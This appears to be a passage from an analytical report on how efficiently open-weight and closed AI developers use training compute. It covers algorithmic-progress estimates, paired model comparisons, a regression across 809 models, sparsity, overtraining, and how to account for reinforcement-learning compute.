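Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. The estimates based on loss cover only pre-training. The benchmark studies also include some post-training, such as the shift to reasoning models, which was worth roughly a factor of ten on some tests. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers prepare models for the kinds of questions they contain. Patel and Han's runs excluded synthetic data and were too small to benefit from methods that help mainly in large runs.

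*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a gain of 3.22-fold a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate from loss, but the agreement may be accidental, because the 3.22-fold figure measures the cost of using a model rather than training one. It comes from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this price fell mostly because developers distilled large models into small ones.

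Summaries of how fast algorithms improve training efficiency therefore depend on which studies they include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold gain a year, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess could change from day to day.

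DeepSeek's V4-Pro provides a rough check because it outperforms GPT-4 with less than half the compute. If performance improves with compute at the rate seen in the first LLaMA family, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 180-fold in 37 months, or 5.4-fold a year. If extra compute improves performance only two-thirds as much, as the flatter slope for Llama 3.1 suggests, the reduction is 11-fold a year. Both figures include the effects of post-training and anything V4-Pro learned from other models, so pre-training methods alone may have improved much more slowly.

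### Larger training runs can gain more

Some algorithmic improvements save different fractions of compute in training runs of different sizes, which a single multiplier for each date can't capture. Suppose the loss above E is A·C^(−a) with an old method and B·C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss, setting the two losses equal shows that the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1 − a/b). This factor is larger for a developer with more compute.

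Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Transformers with LSTMs. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5, a better loss that requires more compute. With the exponent of 0.093 that they measured for Transformers, these results imply that the saving roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

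They also calculated the effect of the Chinchilla scaling laws. Before 2022, the standard advice was to put most additional compute into more parameters and relatively little into more text. Correcting this reduced the compute needed only slightly in small runs, but by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 compute level. Together, the switch to Transformers and this correction account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, reverting four later improvements to the Transformer left its scaling exponent almost unchanged.

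Much of the measured progress could therefore have come from scaling up two old ideas rather than from a steady supply of new ones. The measured rate then depends on which model is used as the baseline. As compute grows, a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

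The evidence for these large savings is thin. The experiments used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI reported results from an earlier version of the study in which the saving grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. In that version, the saving grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.9-fold in the newer results. Extrapolating these two rates over five more tenfold increases gives savings that differ almost fivefold. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also reduce the gap.

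*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nonetheless describes the scale dependence as conclusively shown. It considers an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only when a developer has enough compute to use them. The direction of the scale dependence is plausible, since other researchers have found similar differences between Transformers and LSTMs in speech models, but experiments this small can't establish how strong it is at 10²⁵ FLOP.

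Other improvements may help small runs more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that carefully filtering text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste. A very large run needs so much text that strict filtering would force the developer to repeat documents many times. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

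Closed and open-weight developers both use Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't multiply a tenfold compute advantage any further. It does make that advantage more valuable. With the exponents implied by the newer results, ten times more compute reduces the excess loss by about 14% for LSTMs and 19% for Transformers. If another innovation made loss fall even faster with compute, the same compute gap would produce a larger difference between models, even if every developer adopted the innovation on the same day.

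### How techniques spread

Open-weight developers publish many of their improvements. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the information a model has to keep about earlier tokens, so long texts take fewer resources to process. Its main benefit is lower memory use, which an efficiency multiplier based on FLOP largely doesn't reflect. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task.

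Muon is an optimizer, the part of the training software that computes how to change the parameters after each batch. Millidge (2025) wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Muon was starting to displace AdamW, the usual choice, though he considers better data the main source of past algorithmic gains.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 combines techniques from several developers. It uses a modified form of MLA and a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately. Moonshot AI attributes K3's 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2 to new ways of passing information along the text and between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes.

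K2 came out a year before K3, so the 2.5-fold gain is also roughly the annual rate, close to the 2024 estimate from loss. K3 likely used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is an effective compute of 2.5 to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to K2's methods, or 8 to 25 times K2's compute. The launch post doesn't explain how Moonshot measured the gain or give an error range. Because the baseline is Moonshot's own older model, the figure shows how far its methods advanced, but not whether they are better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

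Copying a new method usually takes months. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Knowing that an approach works encourages rivals to invest in it, and researchers carry knowledge with them when they change employers. Even a developer that understood a new method at once would need to complete a training run, which might take three months.

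Closed developers also learn from open-weight ones. They can read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers and inspect their models, while open-weight developers have to reconstruct much of what closed developers do. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying favors developers with less compute enough to offset a tenfold compute gap.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if both sides have the same efficiency, a 13-fold gap in training compute is also a 13-fold gap in effective compute. The gap is larger if open-weight developers adopt better methods later. For example, if efficiency triples each year and they are seven months behind, closed developers have a further advantage of 3^(7/12), or 1.9, which raises the gap in effective compute to 25-fold. An improvement narrows the gap only if open-weight developers gain more from it, as they may when they train on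 a closed model's outputs.

However, shared progress shortens the time lag. If the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year, a 13-fold gap takes 19 months to cross. If efficiency also triples each year for everyone, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the same gap takes 11 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious tenfold growth in effective compute, which gives a lag of 13 months.

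## Do open-weight models get more capability per unit of compute?

The best open-weight models seem to match the benchmark scores of the more efficient closed models with roughly a third to a sixth of the training compute. The gap is much larger against GPT-4.5 or Grok 4. Openness itself probably causes little of this difference. Models from the same company can differ more in efficiency than a typical open-weight model differs from a typical closed one, and some design choices reduce the FLOP a model needs even when developers are equally skilled.

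Efficiency here means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given ECI score. Dividing a model's score by its compute would give a meaningless number, because the ECI has no true zero.

### Pairs of models with similar scores

Kimi K2.5 has an ECI of 148.2 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table and took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times as much. Grok 4 scores 147.4 and took 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

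K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, so Moonshot could use better methods. If efficiency triples each year, which is close to the 2024 estimate from language-model loss, it improved 1.7-fold in that time. If it grows tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess for all training, it improved threefold. K2.5 also scores 1.8 points lower than GPT-5. The first LLaMA family gained 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate K2.5 would need 1.4 times as much compute to match GPT-5. After both corrections, GPT-5 used about 3 to 5 times as much compute as K2.5.

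The same corrections give these results for other pairs:

| Closed model (ECI) | Open-weight model (ECI) | Compute ratio | Open-weight model came out later by | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 11 | 5.7 months | 3–5 |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 86 | 6.6 months | 28–55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 8 | 3 months | 5–6 |
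| GPT-4.5 (137.7) | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version (137.2) | 115 | 1 month | 89–97 |

Correcting for catch-up progress at Scher's estimated rates of 16- to 57-fold a year would reduce the ratio for GPT-5 and K2.5 to between 1.2 and 2.2. But catch-up progress includes learning from stronger models, so this correction would remove part of the advantage being measured. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them towards the benchmarks, but also thought threefold a year was too low.

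The uncertainty about closed models' compute matters more than either correction. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate "Speculative", which taken literally means the estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. The corrected ratio of GPT-5's compute to K2.5's could then be anywhere from about 0.1 to 150, so GPT-5 might be the more efficient model. The Grok 4 estimate has the same label, but its ratio is so large that even the lowest plausible value is close to 1.

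The comparison with Claude is more certain. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, gives a corrected ratio of 1.6 to 19, so DeepSeek seems to have needed less compute than Anthropic even at the low end. Errors in the scores widen the ratio's range somewhat, since each ECI point corresponds to about 20% of compute at the LLaMA rate.

The closed models also differ greatly from each other in capability per unit of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out three days apart, and Claude scores 4 points higher with less than a tenth of the training compute. Claude's ability to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 lacks, explains part of this difference. Open-weight models vary too. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B are dense models that came out two months apart in 2024. Both score about 129, but Llama took five times as much compute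 to train.

### A regression on 809 models

Comparing pairs leaves a lot of room for choosing convenient ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, instead analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers fitted this equation, in which y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute:

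ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. Ten major companies each have their own developer effect, which the researchers measured relative to a group of small developers. The residual covers what is specific to one model. The researchers estimated β at 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

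Across the whole sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained. Compute matters more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to it. They calculate this by adding up the equation's terms for the top-scoring model of a period. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2-70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between those two models. The increase in compute alone would have added 2.9, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

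This result concerns how the top score rises over time. It doesn't show whether open-weight developers are more efficient than closed ones, which depends on the developer effects. An effect of ν is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). For DeepSeek, ν is 0.282, so the factor is 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3. The published coefficients and standard errors imply these factors for all ten companies:

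| Developer | Models in this period | Compute factor | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Meta | Open-weight | 4.8 | 1–23 |
| Google | Both | 6.2 | 2–19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Mostly open-weight | 7.0 | 2–22 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI | Mostly closed | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| 01.AI | Mostly open-weight | 23 | 9–57 |
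| Microsoft | Open-weight | 60 | 37–99 |
| Nvidia | Open-weight | 61 | 41–92 |

The table shows no clear separation between open-weight and closed developers. The three closed developers rank in the middle, but their intervals are so wide that they could belong anywhere in the table. DeepSeek's factor is not statistically distinguishable from 1, so the regression gives no good evidence that DeepSeek was more efficient than even the small developers.

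The two highest factors probably leave out some compute. Mertens and colleagues list Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, which seems to cover only the retraining after Nvidia cut it down from a larger model. Microsoft trained its Phi models heavily on synthetic data, and Phi's total doesn't include the compute other models used to generate that data.

### How reliable the regression's compute figures are

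Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as 6ND rather than inferring it from benchmark scores, because inferring it would have made their efficiency estimates circular. But for 16 models they used Alan Thompson's estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, and any that he based on a model's performance would reintroduce some of that circularity.

Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's current estimate. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI used its compute more efficiently than the regression suggests. Compute would still explain most of the progress at the closed frontier, because with Epoch AI's figure and the same value of β, the added compute accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5.

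The error for DeepSeek-V3 matters more. The study lists V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6ND with all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. The correct figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times less. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is therefore probably much too low, and any other mixture-of-experts model counted this way would also look less efficient than it was.

Counting V3's active parameters also weakens the main robustness check. That check drops the models with LifeArchitect.ai estimates, so V3 replaces GPT-4.5 as the best late model. Compute still appears to be the largest source of improvement, adding 1.5 to the log-odds, but the active-parameter count reduces this to about 0.5. Scores rose from 30.2% for Llama 2-70B to 73.2% for V3, an increase of 1.8 in log-odds, so better methods and data would account for most of V3's improvement. These numbers are approximate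 because a full correction would also change β. OpenAI reached the frontier largely by adding compute, while DeepSeek got fairly close with only four times the compute of Llama 2-70B.

The largest differences in efficiency are between models from the same company. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much capability from each FLOP as a model at the 10th percentile would get from 41 FLOPs. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold. Some of this variation must come from errors in the compute figures, since an error like the one for V3 ends up partly in the residual. Much of the rest probably reflects post-training. Most of the sample comes from a public leaderboard on which 770 models share 211 base models, and a fine-tuned variant usually has the same compute figure as its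 base model.

Even so, a 41-fold spread is large compared with any plausible difference between the average open-weight and closed developer. Comparing a single pair of models therefore provides little evidence about their developers.

The data end in March 2025, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. The regression therefore covers neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the pairs that include GPT-5, Grok 4 or K2.5.

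### Open and closed models from the same company

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives it an ECI of 140.8. Because the two models have the same developer and nearly the same release date, any difference in efficiency between them can't come from one company having better researchers.

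GPT-5 used 13 times as much compute as the open-weight model and scores 9.2 points higher. At the LLaMA rate, that much extra compute would add 13.6 points. At two-thirds of that rate, as the flatter slope for Llama 3.1 suggests, it would add 9.0. Depending on the rate, the open-weight model is between one and about two times as efficient as GPT-5. Publishing the weights had no large effect on efficiency in either direction.

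Two open-weight models from other companies outscore OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with similar compute. Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B 11 days before gpt-oss-120b, with practically the same compute (4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP). It scores 145.8, 5 points higher than OpenAI's model. DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version scores 142.2 with slightly less compute. If OpenAI had secret methods that saved large amounts of compute, gpt-oss-120b should have beaten both.

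This comparison calls for caution. OpenAI sells access to its closed models, so it had little incentive to publish the best small model it could make. Epoch AI's interval for gpt-oss-120b's ECI is wide, at 135 to 148, and includes Qwen's score. The compute figure is also puzzling. For a model with only about 5.1 billion active parameters, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would correspond to 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Either OpenAI spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning or the estimate is too high. If the true figure were a third as large, gpt-oss-120b would look about three times as efficient, and the comparison with GPT-5 would favor the open-weight model more clearly.

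Alibaba's models provide another control, since the closed Qwen3-Max took about three times as much compute to train as the open-weight Qwen3-235B and came out two months later. The version of Qwen3-Max in Epoch AI's table answers without long reasoning and scores 144.9, while the corresponding version of Qwen3-235B scores 139.1. The 5.8-point difference is almost exactly what the LLaMA rate predicts for three times as much compute, so again the open-weight and closed models appear equally efficient. The agreement is partly luck, because the compute estimate for Qwen3-Max is "Speculative" and its ECI interval is almost 20 points wide.

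Comparisons also have to match reasoning models with reasoning models. Alibaba released both versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both. The reasoning version scores 6.7 points higher, which at the LLaMA rate is equivalent to using 3.6 times as much compute.

### Small models trained on a lot of data

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Some of the figures from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* are:

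| Model | Released | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |

The Chinchilla optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training on more than the optimum wastes some compute, and a scaling law shows roughly how much. Suppose the loss above its floor is A/N^a + B/D^a, with N parameters, D tokens and an exponent a of about 0.35, close to what researchers have measured. The two terms are equal at the optimum. If a developer keeps compute fixed but uses k times as many tokens per parameter, N falls by √k and D rises by √k. The loss above the floor then increases by a factor of

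½ (k^(a/2) + k^(−a/2))

For k = 20, this factor is 1.14. The loss above the floor falls slowly with compute, as C^(−a/2), so the developer would need 2.1 times as much compute to offset the increase. For k = 2, the developer would need only 4% more compute.

Overtraining lowers a model's apparent efficiency by up to about half, so it can't explain why open-weight models look efficient. The best of them reach their scores despite being overtrained. Closed developers may well overtrain their models just as heavily, but they don't publish the token counts that would show it.

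Developers accept this waste because a smaller model costs less to run. Processing a token for a user takes a third as much compute as training on one, so serving a model takes as much compute as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For Kimi K2, that is about 47 trillion tokens. A developer that expects more use than this can save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer.

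The same consideration affects closed models and probably explains some of the spread among them. GPT-4.5 was large and expensive to serve, while the smaller GPT-5 scores 12 points higher with less than a fifth of the compute. OpenAI released the two models in February and August 2025, and its researchers were presumably just as skilled both times. An open-weight model will look extremely efficient compared with GPT-4.5 but only moderately so compared with GPT-5.

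### Sparse models

Leading open-weight developers also tend to build very sparse mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2.5 activates about one in 32 of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek-V3 about one in 18, while Llama 3.1-405B is dense.

Sparsity improves a model at a given amount of compute because inactive parameters can store knowledge without adding FLOPs. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) measured the improvement by fitting a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models with different levels of sparsity. At all five compute budgets in the study, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best design at each budget had more parameters in total but fewer active ones.

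The curves in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), an earlier study of the best level of sparsity, imply that a model activating an eighth of its parameters needs about a third as much compute as a dense model to reach the same loss. A model activating a thirtieth needs about a sixth as much. These estimates come from small experiments, and the savings at 10²⁵ FLOP could differ.

If GPT-5 activates an eighth of its parameters, which is only a guess, K2.5's greater sparsity would give it a twofold advantage. That would explain a good part of the three- to fivefold ratio between them. Sparsity could also explain much of why DeepSeek-V3 scores 4 points higher than Llama 3.1-405B with less than a tenth of the compute. Openness can't be the reason, since both are open-weight models.

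Sparsity also raises the optimal number of training tokens per active parameter, which grows about as fast as the compute saving in the same curves from *Parameters vs FLOPs*. Meta's experiments suggested about 40 tokens per parameter for a large dense model, so a model as sparse as K2.5 should be trained on about 240 per active parameter. K2.5 was trained on about 950, four times as many. By the formula above, this takes 18% more compute than training at the optimal ratio. If 20 tokens per parameter were the right target, it would take 3.4 times as much. Tokens per active parameter therefore exaggerate how overtrained the sparse models are.

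A developer with little compute has good reason to choose high sparsity. If memory is easier to get than training compute, adding inactive experts can improve the model with little extra training compute. A developer with much more compute might activate more of the same total parameters and get a better model, though it would look less efficient per FLOP.

Sparse models also save less chip time than their FLOP counts suggest, because chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips. A sixfold reduction in FLOP may therefore reduce chip-hours by less than sixfold.

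### Does a shortage of compute make developers more efficient?

There is a plausible argument that open-weight models get more capability per unit of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how developers with little compute have to look for savings and are freer to try risky ideas. A failed training run costs a leading closed developer far more, so it may prefer methods it already knows will work.

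Epoch AI nonetheless considers it more likely that the developers with the most compute find better methods faster. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, so these companies can run more tests. They also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models also came from OpenAI and Google.

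The evidence that open-weight developers are more skilled is therefore weak. Distillation more naturally explains why developers behind the frontier would be more efficient, since only they have stronger models to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but not close it. Some open-weight models also do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, which would make them look more efficient than they are.

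Efficiency also varies among open developers. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. The method included distillation, so better data and algorithms account for only part of the reduction.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison of how well open-weight and closed developers use compute should match models that finished training at about the same time, have similar sparsity and cost about the same to serve. The models should either all be reasoning models, with the same limit on how long they can reason, or all be non-reasoning models. The compute figures should include post-training and any teacher model, and should be estimated from token counts or hardware rather than from benchmark scores. The tests should be private.

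No existing pair meets all these conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 match fairly well on date and reasoning, but nobody outside Anthropic knows Claude's sparsity or token count. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b share a developer and a release week, but GPT-5 is a much larger project and estimates of its compute are speculative. A regression could adjust for several of these differences at once with enough data, but Epoch AI's table has only about half a dozen closed models from 2025 with both a compute estimate and an ECI score, and none from 2026.

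Token counts and active parameters for even a few closed models would help more than additional benchmark results. If GPT-5's exact training compute were known, for example, most of the remaining uncertainty in comparing it with K2.5 would come from the ECI scores and the rate of algorithmic progress, which together contribute a factor of perhaps two or three.

The newest models are harder to compare than those of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Max. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, a 2026 newsletter article, emphasizes that Moonshot had far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI and argues that distillation contributed little. By rough estimates, training K3 took 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training Anthropic's largest models of 2026 took 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷,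 so Anthropic may have used 5 to 130 times as much compute for a model that scores slightly higher.

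## What compute do the usual figures leave out?

The compute figures for most open-weight models come from 6ND, which covers only pre-training. The formula omits reinforcement learning, the compute used to generate synthetic data, and every experiment before the final run. Reinforcement learning has added a few percent to the training compute of open-weight models whose developers disclose enough to check, though its share is rising. Experiments are a much larger omission, since final training runs accounted for only a tenth to a quarter of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at the three developers with usable data.

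### Counting reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model first writes a batch of attempts. Writing needs only forward passes, so it costs 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters. Many developers then penalize the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. To measure the drift, the reference model has to calculate how likely it would have been to write each token, which takes another forward pass and another 2N. Training on the attempts costs 6N per token, as in pre-training. For T generated tokens, the total is:

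C ≈ (2 + 2r + 6u)NT

Here r is the number of extra models of the same size that read each attempt, and u is the share of tokens the developer trains on. With one reference model (r = 1) and no discarded attempts (u = 1), the total is 10NT.

Both r and u vary. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to operate websites. They left out the reference model because it slowed training without improving the results. They also found that dropping attempts that scored the same as all the others in their group helped, since the model can't learn anything from them. Leaving out the reference model and dropping half the tokens this way reduces the total to 5NT. If a language model grades open-ended answers, its forward passes have to be added.

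Suppose the developer of a model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, runs 10,000 rounds of 512 attempts. If the attempts average 8,000 tokens, they total about 41 billion tokens.

| Step | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | 2N | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Reference model | 2N | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Training | 6N | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| All steps | 10N | 1.5 × 10²² |

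This is about 0.5% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took. The run's share of chip time would be larger, because chips are slow at writing text one token at a time. If they reach 2% of their 16-bit peak while writing and 35% in the other two steps, which process whole attempts at once, utilization would average 8%. The run would then take about 52,000 hours of H800 chip time, 81% of it for writing. That is 2% of the chip-hours that V3's pre-training took, or four times the run's share in FLOP.

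Attempts also differ in length, so chips can sit idle until the longest one ends. According to codepointer, Moonshot avoided some of this waiting when training Kimi K3 by pausing generation once a set fraction of the attempts was complete and resuming the rest in the next round.

Nobody outside the developers knows typical utilization well. In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. They assume 15 to 35% for pre-training on H800s. An analyst who converts reinforcement-learning hours into FLOP at the pre-training utilization rate will probably get a figure several times too high.

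### How large post-training has become

Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. DeepSeek's disclosures show how quickly that changed:

| Model | Post-training | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 chip-hours | 0.2% of the chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 147,000 chip-hours | 5.5% of V3's chip-hours |
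| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | No total published | Over 10% of the cost |

The first figure is too low. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that V3 learned some of its reasoning from models in the R1 series, and that the 5,000 hours don't include training those models.

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 198 hours on 512 H800s for an experimental version called R1-Zero, about 80 hours on the same chips for R1 itself, and 5,000 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data. At $2 per chip-hour, these come to about $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the same figure, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. At 5 to 20% utilization, R1's post-training took between 2.6 × 10²² and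 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 to 3% of V3's pre-training.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) confirms the figure of more than a tenth, but as a share of cost rather than FLOP. If cost means chip-hours and pre-training ran at 35% utilization, a tenth of the cost corresponds to 1.4–5.7% of the FLOP. V3.2's token counts imply 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴. Post-training at that share would explain less than half of the difference, unless DeepSeek spent well over a tenth.

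DeepSeek used more compute for post-training because it thought open-weight developers had used too little, and that this was one reason their models lagged on hard tasks. It first trained specialist models in six areas. The final model learned from their outputs and then went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later trained specialist models for V4 too.

Kimi K3 had a similar but larger program. Moonshot trained nine models with reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to match them. Training and testing used 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run commands. As a rough estimate, if each sandbox hosted one attempt of 50,000 tokens, at 10N FLOP per token, the total would be 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 9 to 27% of K3's likely pre-training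 compute. With 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would be 2 to 5%. The sandboxes must have hosted fewer than 51 million training attempts, because Moonshot also used sandboxes for evaluation and made copies of them for grading. But some of K3's reinforcement learning probably needed no sandbox.

The length of post-training in days is an even weaker guide to compute. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Post-training for the largest took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. But the institute trained five specialists in parallel and counted only the longest chain of runs, so the days understate the compute. The fine-tuning, which is easier to count, covered 330 billion tokens, about 2% as many as pre-training.

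xAI has made the strongest claim among closed developers, saying that it used its 200,000-chip cluster to run Grok 4's reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", and that new infrastructure and algorithms made this training six times as compute-efficient. If "scale" refers to chip-hours, and the chips reached a quarter to a third of their pre-training utilization during reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning would have taken half of Grok 4's chip time but only 20 to 25% of its FLOP.

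There is some evidence that developers with more compute should spend a larger share of it on reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with small models that learned chess. They pre-trained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. More pre-training makes reinforcement learning work better, but the returns to further pre-training eventually diminish.

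That result applies to a model's first answer. When Shen and colleagues gave models 16 tries at each puzzle, extra pre-training was often the better use of compute. These chess models are too small to establish the right split of compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but the direction fits what developers have done since 2024.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

The growth of post-training can reduce a model's total training compute. By current estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 used about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

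Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning techniques cut the pre-training needed for the same performance tenfold, OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. It could then improve the model further at little expense. When post-training costs 1% as much as pre-training, tripling post-training adds only 2% to the total cost, and Epoch AI thinks tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training.

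According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 because post-training at that scale needed more experiments and more carefully designed tasks than OpenAI had time for. Each attempt by a larger model also uses more compute. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

The drop in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Its evidence is that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This is weak evidence, because that spending also paid for other models.

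Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it from there would double the total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

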